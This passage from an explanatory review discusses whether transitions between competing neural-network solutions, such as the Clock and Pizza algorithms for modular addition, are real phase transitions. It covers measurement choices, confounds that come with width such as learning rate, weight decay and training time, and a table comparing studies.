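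Later work shows that this doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice tests still turned upwards at a certain training loss when measured by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gu and colleagues in which transitions that occurred as model size and the mix of training data changed also appeared in the validation loss. Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters in their experiments when they replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer.

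In the pruning experiments, accuracy fell too gently for Pan and colleagues to locate the boundary, but the loss curves had an obvious crossing. Loss is a continuous score, whereas accuracy treats an answer given with 51% confidence the same as one given with 99%, so accuracy can hide a change as well as exaggerate one.

Even a continuous score can mislead. Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct scores vary for reasons other than the difference between the inputs with how much they vary in total. It is approximately n ÷ √(s² + n²), where s is the variation due to that difference and n is the rest. When s falls from three times n to a third of n, the ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.95. It flattens out near 0 and 1, so networks that differ gradually in s could pile up at the two ends and look like two clusters. Researchers should therefore plot s and n separately before concluding that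 Clock and Pizza networks form distinct groups.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that an S-shaped performance curve is not enough to establish a phase transition and that researchers need continuous measurements inside the network. Such measurements are necessary for the transition between Clock and Pizza because accuracy is 100% on both sides of it.

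### What else changes with width

Widening a network changes several things at once, so even a well-measured boundary can move for reasons other than the one the experimenter is studying.

**Data per parameter.** The transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained have roughly 16,000 parameters at width 32 and 3.2 million at width 512. They all had the same 2,785 training pairs, so the amount of data per parameter fell about 200-fold. A larger modulus would provide more pairs, but it would also change the task. We can't hold both the task and this ratio fixed as width changes, so it would be useful to run the sweep once with the task fixed and once with the ratio fixed.

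**Learning rate and initial scale.** Under standard scaling, the random starting weights of a unit with n inputs have a spread proportional to 1/√n, so units start with values of about the same size at every width. But when AdamW's equal-sized steps reinforce each other, they change the unit's value in proportion to n. Maximal-update scaling corrects for this by lowering the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to 1/n and using smaller starting output weights. It also divides attention scores by the head size instead of its square root, because learned queries and keys tend to align. This directly changes attention strength, so the boundary between Clock and Pizza might move differently under the two kinds of scaling.

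**Weight decay.** In AdamW, a weight usually shrinks at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so correcting the learning rate for width can accidentally weaken the decay. Going from width 128 to 512 under maximal-update scaling would cut the hidden layers' learning rate to a quarter. With Zhong and colleagues' settings, those layers' weights would then shrink by 0.05% per step instead of 0.2%, unless the weight decay were raised from 2 to 8.

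**Training time.** Wide and narrow networks may be at different stages after the same number of steps. This matters especially for Clock networks, since at least one looked like Pizza early in training. The best solution is to measure throughout training and continue until the measurements settle. If that takes too long, we can at least avoid treating runs that have not yet generalised as failures. Kataria did this in a secondary analysis of all 356 of his completed runs, using a statistical model of waiting times in which the 59 runs that had not generalised counted as "not yet".

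Using the same seed at every width doesn't help control any of this. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

Their own results may include an example of these problems. On a task where networks had to count further than in training, widening a four-layer network first lowered average performance and then raised it. The networks that succeeded kept improving with width, so the average dipped because a smaller share of networks succeeded. But the learning rate was 0.001 at every width, and it is unclear whether the dip would remain if the rate were adjusted.

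### The settings side by side

In the table below, "seeds" means at least ten runs per setting, and "clusters" means the researchers also checked whether the runs split into groups. "Growth" means they tested whether the change steepens in larger systems. "Both sides" means they compared outcomes from more than one initial solution or starting point. "Continuous" means they used a score without a cut-off.

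| Setting | Competing solutions | Control parameter | Order parameter | Effect of more width | Tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition with attention (Zhong and colleagues) | Clock, Pizza | Attention rate | Distance irrelevance, gradient symmetricity | Boundary moves towards higher attention rates, favouring Pizza | Continuous, but only in plots |
| Modular arithmetic without attention (Kataria) | Memorising, generalising | Weight decay | Test accuracy | No visible shift in the boundary | None |
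| Modular addition with limited data (Huang and colleagues) | Memorising, generalising | Number of training pairs | Test accuracy | Less data needed to generalise | Seeds |
| Counting letters (Behrens and colleagues) | Relation-based, inventory-based | Type of mixing, feed-forward units | Accuracy, attention patterns | Makes an inventory possible | None |
| In-context prediction (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Memorising, generalising | Number of training tasks | Relative distance | Favours memorising | Continuous |
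| Labelling items (Nguyen and Reddy) | Recalling, copying | Number of training items | Success on new items | Not varied | Seeds, clusters |
| Language models (Morris and colleagues) | Memorising, general patterns | Amount of text | Unintended memorisation in bits | More capacity in total | Continuous |
| Two-layer theory (Rubin and colleagues) | Units aligned with the rule or not | Data, noise | Overlap with the rule | More data needed | Seeds, growth, continuous |
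| Teacher and student (Pérez Ortiz and colleagues) | Memorization, specialization | Examples per weight | Match with the teacher's units | More data needed, as the rule widens too | Both sides, continuous |
| Finding a direction (Montanari and Wang) | Direction found or missed | Examples per input number | Alignment with the direction | Less data needed, from one unit to five | Seeds, growth of the input, both sides |
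| Digit recognition (Pan and colleagues) | Learning, never learning | Dropout in training | Change in loss with more data | Sharper boundary | Seeds, growth (not quantified), continuous |
| Adding longer numbers (Zhao and colleagues) | Success, failure | Width, depth | Accuracy, highest token loss | Success more likely | Seeds, clusters, continuous |

None of these studies ran all the tests on one boundary. For Clock and Pizza, there is not yet a histogram of results across seeds at one setting or a comparison of the transition's steepness at different widths.

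### Why the effects of width disagree

Greater width favours whichever solution benefits more from it. That could be learning the rule in modular addition with limited data, and memorising in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. Neither solution in the Clock and Pizza sweep memorises, so the balance between attention and the feed-forward layer may matter there instead. The direction of width's effect can also depend on whether the task grows with the network, as in the theory of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues.

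The size of a shift, like its direction, is hard to compare across settings. A large shift can mean that width matters a lot or that the other control parameter matters little. In the invented logistic example, each doubling of the width moves the boundary by 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15, which is the effect of width divided by the effect of attention rate. If attention rate had half the effect, the shift would be 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30, even though width would have exactly the same effect on the odds.

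For similar reasons, we can't draw several boundaries on one map. An attention rate of 0.4, a weight decay of 1 and a training set of 3,000 pairs have no common unit. Even the width axes don't match. A width of 128 means a feed-forward layer of 512 units in Zhong and colleagues' transformers, but hidden layers of 128 units in Kataria's networks. Converting both to parameter counts would put them in the same unit but hide which layers had grown.

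We can compare features that don't depend on the units, such as whether the seeds form two clusters and whether the change steepens with size, across settings. We can also compare where the change happens if a theory supplies a common scale. Rubin and colleagues combine the amount of data, the noise, the input size and the width into one number, u, so their theory predicts that networks with very different settings change at the same value of u. Plotting results against u would test this. To do the same for Clock and Pizza, we would need a formula that combines width and attention rate into one number. The straight line that Zhong and colleagues fitted is only a first guess at that formula.
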